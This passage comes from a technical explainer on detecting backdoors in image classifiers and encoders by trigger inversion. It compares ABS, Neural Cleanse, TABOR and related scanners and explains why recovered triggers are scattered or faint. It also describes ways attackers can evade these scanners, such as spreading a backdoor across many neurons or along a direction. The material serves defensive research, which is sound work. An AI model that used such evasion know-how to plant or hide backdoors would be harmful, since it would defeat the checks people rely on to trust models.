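- $w_3\sum m_{i,j}$ keeps the mask small, using the same L1 norm as Neural Cleanse.
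- $-w_4\,\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')$ rewards similarity to the original image. SSIM, the structural similarity index, runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 for identical images.

If the mask's sum exceeds a set limit, the loss also includes that sum multiplied by a much larger weight. Liu and colleagues usually set the limit at 6% of the image, or about 61 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

This cost function does not include the target label. ABS searches for a trigger that activates a neuron, which should in turn produce the label, and then tests whether it does. A later version, which Liu released for the TrojAI competition, adds a term that directly raises the target label's score. This makes the method more like Neural Cleanse, with the neuron as an extra guide.

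Knowing the neuron also does not determine what shape the trigger should have. Liu and colleagues describe the mask as containing only zeros and ones, but their algorithm starts from a random mask and adjusts each entry by its gradient, which produces fractions. As in Neural Cleanse, the size penalty does not depend on whether the covered pixels are neighbours. SSIM compares small neighbourhoods of pixels, but the paper uses it for a different kind of trigger.

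The other kind of trigger is a photographic filter. The attacker trains the model to respond to, for example, an Instagram filter that turns a photograph yellowish and raises its contrast. No fixed mask can describe this trigger, because the pixel changes differ from image to image. ABS instead searches for a transformation that combines each pixel with the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels around it, and the SSIM term keeps the result recognisable. The weight on SSIM has to stay moderate, since the recovered filters succeeded on 98% of images at the default weight of 10 but only 25% at 100.

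### Results on backdoored and clean models

Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored models, far more than the six in the Neural Cleanse experiments, and 144 clean ones. They trained 170 of the backdoored models themselves, using five patches, two faint perturbations spread over the image and two Instagram filters as triggers. Most of the pixel triggers covered about 6% of the image. The other seven models came from earlier papers, including *BadNets* and *Neural Cleanse*.

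For each model, the scanner received one image per label. It used 30% of these images to search for a trigger and the rest to measure the trigger's success rate. The table compares the highest rate among clean models with the range of rates for the planted triggers.

| Dataset | Network | Clean models tested | Highest rate, clean | Rates, backdoored |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 20 | 80% | 90–100% |
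| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 20 | 80% | 90–100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet32 | 20 | 60% | 90–100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 20 | 60% | 90–100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | NiN | 20 | 33% | 97–100% |
| GTSRB | VGG | 20 | 65% | 95–100% |
| GTSRB | ResNet110 | 20 | 53% | 93–100% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | VGG16 | 1 | 20% | 90–100% |
| VGG-Face (faces) | VGG | 1 | 10% | 100% |
| Age (age groups) | Small convolutional network | 1 | 38% | 100% |
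| USTS (US traffic signs) | Fast R-CNN | 1 | 5% | 77–98% |

The two groups do not overlap within any row, but on CIFAR-10 they come within ten percentage points of each other. One image per label gives only ten images for CIFAR-10, so each image changes a success rate by at least ten points. According to the notes to Liu's code, which comes with sets of 10 and 50 images, using more images makes the results more stable.

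In the examples that Liu and colleagues printed, the recovered patches closely resembled the planted ones, though some appeared in a different part of the image. These models responded to the trigger anywhere in the image, so the recovered trigger's position depended only on where the search had started. The white squares in the Neural Cleanse experiments did not allow such a test.

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 age and gender classifiers from a public repository, without knowing whether anyone had tampered with them. One recovered pattern made an age model assign 88.1% of 1,000 test images to the group aged 25 to 32, while no other age model exceeded 57%. The researchers called that model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". A gender model reached 85.9% for "female", but other gender models reached 83%. Because there were only two classes, many of the images probably belonged to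 the target class already.

### Comparison with Neural Cleanse

The two methods differed most in how the size of the planted trigger affected detection. On a CIFAR-10 model with the VGG design, Neural Cleanse detected all triggers that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6% and none that were larger, as expected from the shortcut argument.

The 6% boundary does not always hold, however. Wang and colleagues flagged both of their Trojan models, even though the planted triggers were slightly larger than 6%. Liu and colleagues could not check this on face models with 2,622 labels because their run of Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours.

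ABS also has a size restriction. With the mask limit at 6%, its recovered triggers succeeded on every image when the planted trigger covered up to 10%, but the success rate fell to 33% for planted triggers of 14% and 40% for those of 25%. Raising the limit to match the planted trigger brought the success rate back to at least 85%. ABS is therefore insensitive to trigger size, as Liu and colleagues describe it, only if the defender guesses a high enough limit. They ran this experiment only on backdoored models, and a higher limit would presumably also help the search find patterns that work as triggers in clean models.

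Neural Cleanse also needed more images. For triggers covering 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, it detected about 67% of the backdoored models with all 50,000 training images and 20% with ten. With so few images, the search can easily find a small pattern that happens to send all of them to a label the backdoor doesn't target. Changing Neural Cleanse's settings helped little. One change raised detection on the VGG models to 60% but reduced the share of clean models that passed the test to 72%.

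The result of Neural Cleanse also depends on where its search starts. Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle as the trigger for the label "airplane" and ran Neural Cleanse from different random starting points. It had a 60% chance of recovering something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of returning a pattern that looked like a wing. Both patterns make the model answer "airplane", but the wing may be no smaller than the patterns for other labels, in which case the outlier test misses the backdoor.

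The headline detection rates for ABS and Neural Cleanse measure different quantities, which makes the comparison less informative. The ABS figures are the average success rate of its recovered triggers, while the Neural Cleanse figures are the share of models in which it flagged the right label. For pixel triggers on the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models that Liu and colleagues trained, the paper reports 98% to 100% for ABS. It reports 7% to 33% for Neural Cleanse with one image per label and 60% to 78% with the full training set. A recovered trigger that works on 98% of images does not mean that ABS would catch 98% of backdoored models, especially when a trigger recovered from a clean model can reach 80%. The individual success rates in the table above are better evidence that ABS separates backdoored models from clean ones.

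ABS was usually faster too. On the deepest traffic-sign network it took 26 minutes, compared with 14 hours for Neural Cleanse. On the same network design with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the times were 21 and 23 minutes. The time for ABS depends more on the number of neurons than on the number of labels. ABS took five hours on a face model with millions of neurons, and nearly all of that time went to varying activations. K-Arm, a later scanner by some of the same researchers, concentrates on the labels whose triggers are shrinking fastest. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* puts K-Arm's scanning time at 62% to 99% below that of ABS and Neural Cleanse.

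### The deer antlers

The clean CIFAR-10 models that reached 80% had no planted trigger. Liu and colleagues found that the patterns from these models contained shapes resembling antlers. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and some clean models had learned to rely on them so heavily that an antler-like pattern could make them classify most other images as deer. Among the 20 clean VGG models, two reached 80% and most stayed below 65%.

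ABS can still mistake a natural feature for a planted trigger, even though it examines the model's neurons. A neuron that responds to antlers can pass every test in ABS, since it may raise one label's score far above the rest, do so on all the images, and respond to a pattern that doesn't affect other neurons. Neural Cleanse also produced an antler-like pattern for the deer label in a model whose planted trigger targeted "airplane".

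Such false alarms are more likely when searching for triggers that work on only one source class, because a pattern that has to fool one class is easier to find than one that has to fool nine. Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with ten triggers, each of which made the model classify images of one class as the next, and searched one class at a time. ABS found nine of the ten. But in a clean model, the pattern it recovered for "deer" succeeded on 100% of the test images and again looked like antlers.

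They suggested checking whether the recovered pattern also occurs in clean images of the target class. Ex-Ray, a later method from the same group, makes a similar comparison using neurons. Given two classes, say dog and deer, it finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between dog and deer images, also swap the model's predictions. It then finds the equivalent set for dog images with and without the recovered trigger. If the two sets overlap substantially, the trigger probably consists of ordinary deer features. Reese and colleagues report that Ex-Ray improved ABS's accuracy by 17% to 41%, so features like antlers must have caused a large share of its errors.

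### One trigger per label, one neuron per trigger

Liu and colleagues assume that each target label has a single trigger, which works on images of every other class. They also assume that raising one neuron's activation is enough to raise the target label's score. Their own models fitted the second assumption well. ABS found between two and eight such neurons per model on average, and searching with all of them at once produced triggers that looked no better than those from a single neuron.

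Liu and colleagues also tried to defeat ABS with three further attacks, in which they trained models with a penalty meant to spread the backdoor over many neurons or to make stamped and clean images produce similar activations. ABS still detected all of these models, though it had to examine 40 neurons instead of 10. The researchers stopped strengthening the penalty once accuracy on clean images had dropped by more than 3%, so an attacker willing to accept a less accurate model might have evaded detection.

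Results on models built by other people were mixed. In the first four TrojAI rounds on image classification, trigger inversion by the Purdue group, which includes the inventors of ABS, achieved an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. The group released a version of ABS for those rounds but was also developing other scanners, so these AUCs may not reflect ABS alone.

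*DeBackdoor* (2025) reports much lower detection rates for ABS. For patches that send every class to one target, ABS detected 37% of backdoored models on CIFAR-10, 56% on GTSRB, 67% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet and 71% on MNIST. Neural Cleanse detected 90%, 100%, 75% and 83% respectively, the reverse of the ranking that Liu and colleagues reported. For patches that affect only one source class, ABS detected 35% to 56% and Neural Cleanse 0% to 23%, although Liu and colleagues had not mainly aimed to detect such attacks.

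Most of these numbers date from 2023, because *DeBackdoor* took them from *FreeEagle*, which introduced a competing scanner. The false alarm rate was at most 5% in every case. Keeping it that low may have put ABS at a particular disadvantage, since patterns like the antlers mean the defender must require a very high success rate before flagging a model.

*DeBackdoor* also found that ABS did worse than the paper's own scanner on models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. It attributes this to ABS's assumption that a small set of neurons carries the backdoor. That explanation is plausible, but a low detection score alone does not establish it, and the comparison did not measure how many neurons were involved.

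In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) found prominent backdoor neurons in models produced by 12 common attacks, but also showed that an attacker can spread the backdoor's effect through the network. Abbasi and colleagues likewise list distributed triggers among the main limits of defences that inspect neurons.

Two studies describe a backdoor as a direction instead. In a layer with 512 neurons, a direction is a list of 512 numbers that give the relative change in each neuron's activation. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) took 100 clean CIFAR-10 images and moved their internal representations step by step towards those of the same images with a trigger. The probability of the target label rose steeply between about 30% and 70% of the way along and was high for every image by the end. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*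 (2026) finds such directions in a newer type of network.

ABS can detect a backdoor of this kind if one neuron accounts for most of the direction. If the trigger shifts 200 neurons slightly, changing any one of them reproduces only a small part of the shift, and the class score may hardly change. On this view, the assumption of one trigger per label also looks doubtful, because any pattern that shifts the activations far enough in the right direction should work, even if the attacker did not plant it. Both studies calculated the direction from images carrying the known trigger, so a defender who does not know the trigger could not repeat the calculation.

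## Why does the search return scattered or faint pixels?

Recovered triggers are often scattered, especially if the label has no planted trigger, the images are large, or the attacker varied the trigger's position during training. When an attacker stamps the same small patch in the same place on small images, the search tends to return a roughly compact pattern, as it did for the white squares in the Neural Cleanse experiments.

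*TABOR* (2019), a proposed successor to Neural Cleanse, trained one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier and examined the patterns that trigger inversion found in each. Many of the patterns unrelated to the planted trigger were extremely scattered or far too large. Others were dense and about the size of a sticker, but they covered the traffic sign itself, so a compact result does not prove that the search has found the planted trigger. The search formula printed in the paper has no penalty on size, which may explain some of the large patterns.

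The problem is worse on larger images. Of the four models that Wang and colleagues trained with a white square as the trigger, the one with the largest images, 224 by 224 pixels, had the poorest match in size between the recovered and planted triggers. In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), Neural Cleanse returned changes spread across the whole image when tested on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also reports more dispersed patterns on high-resolution images, although its planted triggers were partly transparent, which probably made them harder to recover. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many mask values as one of 32 by 32, so the search has far more ways to make the model output a given label.

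A recovered trigger may not look like a sticker because it is scattered (made up of separate strong pixels) or faint (changing many pixels weakly). Many triggers are both. Scatter comes mainly from what the search minimises, while faintness has more to do with how the search adjusts the mask and colours together.

### What the L1 norm leaves out

The L1 norm does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. A mask that fully covers 16 pixels of a 32-by-32 image has an L1 norm of 16 whether those pixels form a 4-by-4 block or are isolated from one another.

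Other measures do distinguish the two arrangements. One is the number of connected pieces, where two covered pixels belong to the same piece if they share an edge or if a chain of covered pixels links them. Another is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values:

$$\mathrm{TV}(m)=\sum_{i,j}|m_{i,j}-m_{i,j+1}|+\sum_{i,j}|m_{i,j}-m_{i+1,j}|$$

For a mask of zeros and ones, total variation counts the edges between covered and uncovered pixels. The block has four such edges on each of its four sides, for a total of 16. The 16 isolated pixels have four each, for a total of 64. These totals assume that none of the pixels touch the border of the image. A block in a corner has only two exposed sides, so its total variation is 8. The table also includes a very faint mask with the same L1 norm.

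| Mask on a 32-by-32 image | L1 norm | Pixels changed | Connected pieces | Total variation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4-by-4 block, fully covered | 16 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 16 isolated pixels, fully covered | 16 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Every pixel at 1/64 strength | 16 | 1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The faint mask has the lowest total variation of the three because its neighbouring values are equal. Total variation therefore detects scatter but not faintness, while a count of the changed pixels detects faintness but not scatter.

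Some later versions of Neural Cleanse add a penalty on shape, but it can be weak. The implementation in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses total variation, with a twentieth of the weight given to the L1 norm. If both terms are plain sums, the combined penalty is only 14% higher for the 16 isolated pixels than for the block.

### Why the cheapest mask has gaps

A penalty that ignores arrangement allows scattered pixels, without favouring them, whenever separate pixels can produce the target label with a smaller penalty than neighbouring ones. A simplified model can show this. In a strip of six pixels, covering a pixel adds a fixed amount, that pixel's gain, to the target label's score, and covering it halfway adds half as much. A real network behaves like this only for small changes, so the model is only an illustration.

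Suppose the score has to rise by 2.0 for the model to choose the target label. The search then solves

$$\min_{m}\sum_i m_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i g_i m_i\ge 2.0,\qquad 0\le m_i\le 1$$

where $g_i$ is the gain of pixel $i$. The table gives a set of invented gains and two solutions.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gain | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
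| Cheapest mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 2.43 |
| Cheapest solid run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The mask with the least total coverage takes pixels in descending order of gain. Pixels 1 and 3 contribute 1.7, and pixel 5 supplies the remaining 0.3 at about 43% coverage (0.3 / 0.7). A sticker has to cover whole pixels without gaps. The best three neighbouring pixels contribute only 1.9, so the sticker needs four, and pixels 1 to 4 contribute exactly 2.0. Pixels 2 and 4 make up half of the sticker's area but add only 0.3 to the score.

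The scattered pattern uses less total coverage than the solid run partly because it covers pixel 5 incompletely. But even if every pixel had to be fully covered or left alone, pixels 1, 3 and 5 would need a total coverage of 3, still less than the solid run. Such uneven gains are plausible in an image classifier because its early layers often respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, so brightening one pixel may raise the target label's score while brightening the next lowers it.

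The same model also explains the compact results. If the gains were 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the smallest mask would cover pixels 2 and 3 and about 71% of pixel 4, which form a single piece. Training on a white square in a fixed corner should produce gains like these, with the useful pixels next to each other.

When a trigger appeared in many positions during training, no fixed group of pixels has such an advantage. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) addresses this harder case, in which the trigger may have any shape and colour and appear anywhere in the image. It found that even with a penalty on the size of the mask, the recovered triggers "can still be scattered and unrealistic", which it attributes to the enormous number of possible triggers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives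 the same explanation and credits the 2022 paper's added preference for connected shapes with making the reconstructions less fragmented.

The strip of pixels cannot explain faint triggers, however. Its lowest-penalty solution never needs more than one partly covered pixel, whatever the gains are, but Neural Cleanse often returns hundreds of them.

### How a mask becomes faint

Tao and colleagues, whose trigger inversion method has no separate mask, ran Neural Cleanse ten times on a clean CIFAR-10 model, looking for a pattern that would make it classify planes as dogs. A large portion of the mask values were between 0 and 0.1, so those pixels kept at least 90% of their original value.

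They attribute the faint values to the stamping formula, which multiplies the mask by the pattern, so a pixel's mask value and colour are each useful only if the other is already suitable.

An invented example shows how the search can get stuck in a local optimum, a dead end that small steps cannot escape even though a better solution exists. A pixel has an original brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and covering it fully with white would raise the target label's score. The search has reached a pattern brightness of 0.4 and a mask value of 0.05. Since the pattern is darker than the original pixel, covering more of the pixel would lower the target's score, so gradient descent reduces the mask. It also brightens the pattern, but the slope for the pattern is multiplied by the mask value, so it is only a twentieth of what it would be at full coverage. The mask may fade almost to zero before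 the pattern becomes brighter than the original, and then neither number has much effect on the loss. The white pixel would have been better, but the small steps available from this starting point lead away from it.

Neural Cleanse uses the Adam optimiser, which takes larger steps for numbers whose slopes have been small. This should help with the slow colour changes, but it does not make the search cover a pixel whose current colour is harmful. If the search drops pixels that could have contributed a lot, it has to make up the missing effect with small changes elsewhere.

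The size penalty does little to prevent scattered or faint masks. If each of 40 pixels adds 0.5 to the score when fully covered, covering four of them fully adds 2.0, and so does covering all 40 at a tenth of full strength. Both masks have an L1 norm of 4, so they receive the same penalty. The tanh curve may also leave faint pixels in the mask because it flattens at both ends, where a mask value of 0.05 changes only about a fifth as fast as a value of 0.5.

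To show the local optima, Tao and colleagues plotted how the loss changes when the solution moves along two random directions. The plot for Neural Cleanse has several dips, while the plot for their own method slopes down to one lowest point. Two directions are a small sample of a space with thousands of dimensions, so the plots are weak evidence at best.

A test of the new method's parts gives stronger evidence that the formula matters. The method uses two adjustable numbers per pixel, one for brightening and one for darkening. Each controls a tanh curve with a flat end at zero change, where a pixel can easily settle. When the researchers used a single number for both directions, zero change fell on the steepest part of the curve. This version succeeded on 91% of images, compared with 80% for the full method, but only by altering all 1,024 pixels, compared with an average of 38.7. Both versions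 were tested on the same model, images and pair of classes, so the difference must have come from how the search represented a change.

### Pixel counts with and without a mask

Tao and colleagues compared the two methods mostly on clean models, where any trigger they found was a natural backdoor. Each search used images from one class and tried to make the model classify them as another. It aimed for a 90% success rate on those images, and the researchers then measured success on images the search had not used.

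For planes and dogs on CIFAR-10, the Neural Cleanse trigger altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels and succeeded on 66% of unseen images, while the mask-free trigger altered 39 and succeeded on 83%. When the researchers removed the faintest pixels from the Neural Cleanse trigger, its success rate began to fall quickly once about 150 remained. Most of the faint pixels were therefore unnecessary, but the trigger still needed several times as many pixels as the mask-free one.

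The table extends the comparison to all class pairs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a set of house-number photographs) and to eight pairs on ImageNet. "Trimmed" means that the researchers removed the faintest pixels from the Neural Cleanse trigger until it was as small as the mask-free one.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse, trimmed | Mask-free method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, average success rate | 65.5% | 39.8% | 78.2% |
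| SVHN, average success rate | 76.6% | 75.9% | 83.2% |
| ImageNet, average success rate | 42.3% | not given | 62.3% |
| ImageNet, pixels altered | 25,688–29,165 | not given | 432–822 |

On ImageNet, Neural Cleanse altered about 26,000 pixels for most class pairs, roughly half the image, while the mask-free method needed several hundred. For one pair, sea turtles classified as kangaroos, trimming the Neural Cleanse trigger from about 27,000 pixels to 822 reduced its success rate from 28% to 22%. The mask-free trigger, also 822 pixels, had a success rate of 70%.

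Trimming the faint pixels made almost no difference on SVHN, where most of them were left over from the search and had little effect. Tao and colleagues suggest that this is because recognising digits is a simpler task, in which a few pixels can form a shape such as a 1. On CIFAR-10, the faint pixels often contributed to the trigger's effect. In the worst case, planes classified as horses, the trimmed trigger succeeded on only 7.3% of images.

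Counting altered pixels puts Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage, because a barely changed pixel counts as much as a fully covered one and the method does not try to minimise the count. In a separate measurement on CIFAR-10, using the same network design, the Neural Cleanse masks had an average L1 norm of 53.5, while the mask-free triggers altered an average of 43.9 pixels. The units differ, but the figures suggest that Neural Cleanse applies a similar total amount of change and spreads it over many more pixels.

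The gap in success rates may also depend on the number of images, which was 50 for the ImageNet searches in the table. A later test used 100 images and slightly rotated and rescaled them at random during the search. For four target classes, the Neural Cleanse triggers succeeded on 80% to 82% of unseen images and the mask-free triggers on 78% to 84%, though the Neural Cleanse triggers still altered many more pixels than the mask-free ones. The low rates in the table therefore reflect overfitting to a small sample as well as faint masks.

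ABS also applies its triggers with a mask and a pattern, and Tao and colleagues found a similar weakness in it, though they tested only one pair of classes. ABS altered 84 pixels to make the classifier label planes as cars and succeeded on 38% of images, while the mask-free method altered only 38 pixels and succeeded on 78%.

### Small rotations and changes of scale

Faint and scattered triggers are also fragile. On ImageNet, most of the Neural Cleanse triggers that Tao and colleagues tested almost entirely stopped working when the stamped image was rotated by 2 degrees or shrunk to 96% of its original size. The mask-free trigger for "kangaroo" kept a success rate of around 40% under most of the changes they tried. They ran all of these tests on image files, without printing or photographing the triggers.

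These changes look small to a person, but they can move part of the image by several pixels. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 2-degree rotation about the centre moves a pixel at the middle of one side by almost four pixels. Shrinking the image to 96% of its original width moves the same pixel by about four and a half. Both operations usually also blend neighbouring pixels, which weakens an isolated pixel but has little effect on the inside of a solid block.

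The triggers are fragile partly because the search normally uses every image at exactly the same angle and scale. Randomly varying the angle by up to 1 degree and the scale by up to 1% during the search made the triggers from both methods more robust. The table gives some of the resulting success rates, with Neural Cleanse before the slash and the mask-free method after it.

| Target class | Unchanged | Rotated by 2° | Scaled to 96% | Scaled to 88% |
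|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Snowbird | 80% / 78% | 46% / 26% | 46% / 64% | 0% / 16% |
| Robin | 80% / 84% | 50% / 46% | 56% / 70% | 16% / 46% |
| Black grouse | 82% / 82% | 6% / 42% | 48% / 68% | 0% / 30% |
| Kangaroo | 80% / 78% | 38% / 54% | 52% / 60% | 0% / 50% |

Neural Cleanse did better on two of the four classes after a 2-degree rotation. But over the full range of rotations and scales, including the unchanged images, its triggers averaged 35.6% and the mask-free triggers 47.5%. The Neural Cleanse triggers averaged only 18.0% when trimmed to the smaller size. Altering few pixels is therefore not enough to make a trigger robust, because the search also has to choose pixels that keep their effect when the image is rotated or scaled.

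### What faint masks do to detection

A poor-looking trigger is good enough for detecting a backdoor if the target label still stands out from the others. Tao and colleagues tested this by replacing the Neural Cleanse-based search in K-Arm, the scanner that concentrates on the most promising labels, with their own. They used 100 models from each of three TrojAI rounds, half of them clean. Accuracy stayed at 85% in round 2 and rose from 91% to 92% in round 3 and from 87% to 89% in round 4.

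The recovered triggers changed more than the accuracy did. In two examples where the planted trigger was a solid polygon, the number of altered pixels fell from 381 to 86 and from 616 to 351. The accuracy differences of one or two percentage points among 100 models could easily be due to chance. K-Arm compares labels within the same model, so if faint masks enlarge the triggers for all labels, the target label can still have the smallest trigger.

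The benefit was clearer for triggers that cover the whole image. One such attack, WaNet, bends the image slightly, which changes different pixels in different photographs. On four public WaNet models, the anomaly index from Neural Cleanse ranged from 1.03 to 1.74, below the threshold of 2. With the mask-free search it ranged from 2.25 to 3.15, so the test flagged all four. According to Tao and colleagues, these models had learned to respond to simple features such as curly lines, so a small pattern could activate the backdoor even though the planted trigger affected the entire image. Neural Cleanse found only large patterns, about the same size as those for other labels.

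They also planted a faint trigger that covered the whole image in a CIFAR-10 model, where the index rose from 0.77 to 2.28. These results show that a better search can reveal backdoors that Neural Cleanse misses. But the paper does not give indices for clean versions of the models, so it is unclear how many false alarms the more sensitive search would cause.

### Pruned pixels and rival patterns

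Even if the search never got stuck, it could return something other than the planted trigger because, as Wang and colleagues pointed out, the size penalty removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need.

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) saw a similar effect in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. When they enlarged a planted square almost eightfold, from 25 to 196 pixels, the L1 norm of the recovered trigger rose only about fourfold, from 36 to 151. They think the network learns only part of the trigger during the attack. But in *TABOR*, the trigger recovered for the true target label covered the whole planted trigger and extended beyond it.

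Many unrelated patterns can also produce the same label. *TABOR* attributes this to the shape of the loss, which has so many local optima that the search can find some solution for any label of any deep network, clean or backdoored. Hu and colleagues ran the search several times on each model and rewarded each new pattern for differing from the earlier ones, which gave them a set of distinct candidates. That set may or may not include a pattern resembling the planted trigger.

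The recovered pattern also depends on the random starting point, as with the yellow rectangle and the wing in the ABS experiments. Tao and colleagues ran their turtle-to-kangaroo search on both a server and a desktop computer. Neural Cleanse altered 26,583 pixels in one run and 17,516 in the other, while the mask-free method altered 822 and 818. To get a reliable size for each pair of classes, they ran the search three times and kept the smallest result. A single recovered trigger is thus only one of many possible results, and a defender who wants to judge its shape should repeat the search from several starting points.

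### Spread in clean encoders, clusters in backdoored ones

Scatter may also differ between clean and backdoored models. Feng and colleagues studied image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of a class label. Other developers can train classifiers on these embeddings. An attacker can backdoor an encoder so that all images containing a trigger get nearly the same embedding, and any classifier built on that encoder may inherit the backdoor.

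An encoder has no labels to scan, so the DECREE method searches for one trigger that makes the embeddings of different images almost identical. Much like Neural Cleanse, it builds the trigger from a mask and a pattern and minimises the L1 norm of the mask. It measures agreement by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The planted trigger raised the average similarity between images from 0.24 to 0.99 in one backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one.

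The planted trigger in the main experiments was a white square in the bottom right corner. For each of six settings, Feng and colleagues showed one pattern recovered from a clean encoder and one from a backdoored encoder. The patterns from clean encoders were spread over almost the whole image. Those from backdoored encoders used far fewer pixels and clustered towards the bottom right corner, though they did not reproduce the square exactly.

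This fits the strip of pixels described earlier. Training on the square gives the pixels in that corner unusually high gains, so the search can get most of its effect from them. A clean encoder has no such region, so the search has to combine small contributions from pixels all over the image.

The pictures are only weak evidence that the arrangement of the pixels reveals a backdoor. They show 12 of the 444 encoders in the study, and Feng and colleagues did not measure how spread out the patterns were. They also planted squares in the centre and the upper left corner, but reported only the sizes of the recovered triggers for those positions. Size alone could explain much of the contrast, since a pattern that needs most of the image cannot fit into a corner. DECREE uses only size, flagging an encoder if the L1 norm of its recovered trigger is less than 10% of the largest possible value. That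 rule correctly classified 109 of the 111 clean encoders and 330 of the 333 backdoored ones. Testing whether arrangement adds any information would require comparing clean and backdoored encoders whose recovered triggers are about the same size.

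## Can the search be made to return compact triggers?

Researchers can steer the search towards compact triggers by penalising scattered masks, or by having it adjust the outline of a single region instead of separate pixels. With these penalties, recovered triggers have looked more like stickers. Detection improves less than appearance does, and the improvement is harder to measure and depends on the attacker having planted a trigger of the expected form.

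### Four penalties in TABOR

TABOR keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse and adds four terms to the loss. *TABOR* designs them to counter faults that its authors had seen in recovered triggers, such as scatter, excessive size and covering the traffic sign itself:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_1&=\lambda_1\big(\lVert m\rVert_1+\lVert m\rVert_2\big)+\lambda_2\big(\lVert \Delta'\rVert_1+\lVert \Delta'\rVert_2\big)\\
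R_2&=\lambda_3\,s(m)+\lambda_4\,s(\Delta')\\
R_3&=\lambda_5\,\ell\big(y,\,f((1-m)\,x)\big)\\
R_4&=\lambda_6\,\ell\big(y_t,\,f(m\,\Delta)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

$R_1$ penalises the size of the mask and of $\Delta'=(1-m)\Delta$, the pattern's colours outside the mask. It measures size with both the L1 norm and the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares).

$R_2$ penalises scatter. The function $s$ adds up the squared differences between neighbouring values, so it is total variation with squares in place of absolute values. The two are equal for masks of zeros and ones but differ when pixels are partly covered. An edge that drops from 1 to 0 in one step adds 1 to the penalty, while an edge that fades out over ten steps of 0.1 adds 0.1. The penalty is therefore lower for blurred edges, which a real sticker doesn't have.

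$R_3$ blacks out the area under the mask and penalises the mask if the model no longer gives the image its true label $y$. This discourages patterns that hide the sign. The term is based on the paper's assumption that attackers place simple shapes in a corner, where they do not obstruct the object.

$R_4$ requires the model to classify the trigger alone, on a black background, as the target label $y_t$. The idea comes from methods that explain a classifier's decision by looking for the smallest set of pixels that produces it. Here it is meant to remove surplus pixels around the planted trigger.

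Judging by the weights, $R_4$ seems to have had much more influence than the scatter penalty. Read as powers of ten, the weights for the traffic-sign models are 10⁻⁷ on the mask's scatter and 10⁻² on $R_4$, and the search scales all the weights by the same factor. At those values, replacing a solid block of 16 pixels with 16 isolated ones adds about 0.000005 to the loss. A rise of 1 in the cross-entropy inside $R_4$ adds 0.01, about 2,000 times as much. The paper does not test the four terms separately, so its results do not show which of them made the triggers more compact.

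### How well TABOR's triggers matched the planted ones

The main experiment used traffic sign images at 32 by 32 pixels and images from 50 ImageNet classes at 224 by 224. For each dataset, the researchers trained 20 backdoored models, using as the trigger a square or a Firefox logo in one corner of the image, in five sizes. They measured precision, the share of the recovered mask that lies on the planted trigger, and recall, the share of the planted trigger that the recovered mask covers. The table gives averages over the 20 models, calculated from the paper's individual results.

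| Dataset | Measure | Neural Cleanse | TABOR |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Traffic signs | Precision | 60% | 92% |
| Traffic signs | Recall | 43% | 52% |
| ImageNet | Precision | 56% | 82% |
| ImageNet | Recall | 4% | 33% |

The triggers TABOR found were mostly in the right place but incomplete. On ImageNet, their recall (the share of the planted trigger they covered) averaged a third, and was only 13% when the planted trigger was a Firefox logo. Because a pixel masked at half opacity counts as half covered, low recall can mean either a small fragment or a faint mask.

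For detection, TABOR replaces mask size with a score that combines the trigger's area, its scatter, its success rate and two accuracies similar to those in $R_3$ and $R_4$. The paper reports that this score detected the backdoors far more reliably than Neural Cleanse did, although it usually also flagged some labels that were not backdoor targets. The evaluation included only one clean model per dataset, which is too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

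Later tests only partly confirmed TABOR's advantage over Neural Cleanse. Hu and colleagues compared the two methods on models from the first four TrojAI rounds. TABOR had AUCs of 0.71 and 0.66 in rounds 1 and 2, ahead of Neural Cleanse at 0.50 and 0.63. In rounds 3 and 4, TABOR fell to 0.50 and 0.52, which is about chance, while Neural Cleanse reached 0.61 and 0.58. TABOR assumes that triggers sit in the corners of the image, but TrojAI's could sit on the traffic sign itself.

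*Towards inspecting and eliminating trojan backdoors in deep neural networks* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the published version of TABOR, no longer lists scatter among the typical faults of false triggers. It concentrates on size and removes surplus pixels in a separate pruning step. Guo and colleagues also say that their new outlier test greatly improves Neural Cleanse when it is the only change made. If so, part of TABOR's gain in detection comes from better scoring, regardless of the triggers' shape.

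### Counting connected pieces

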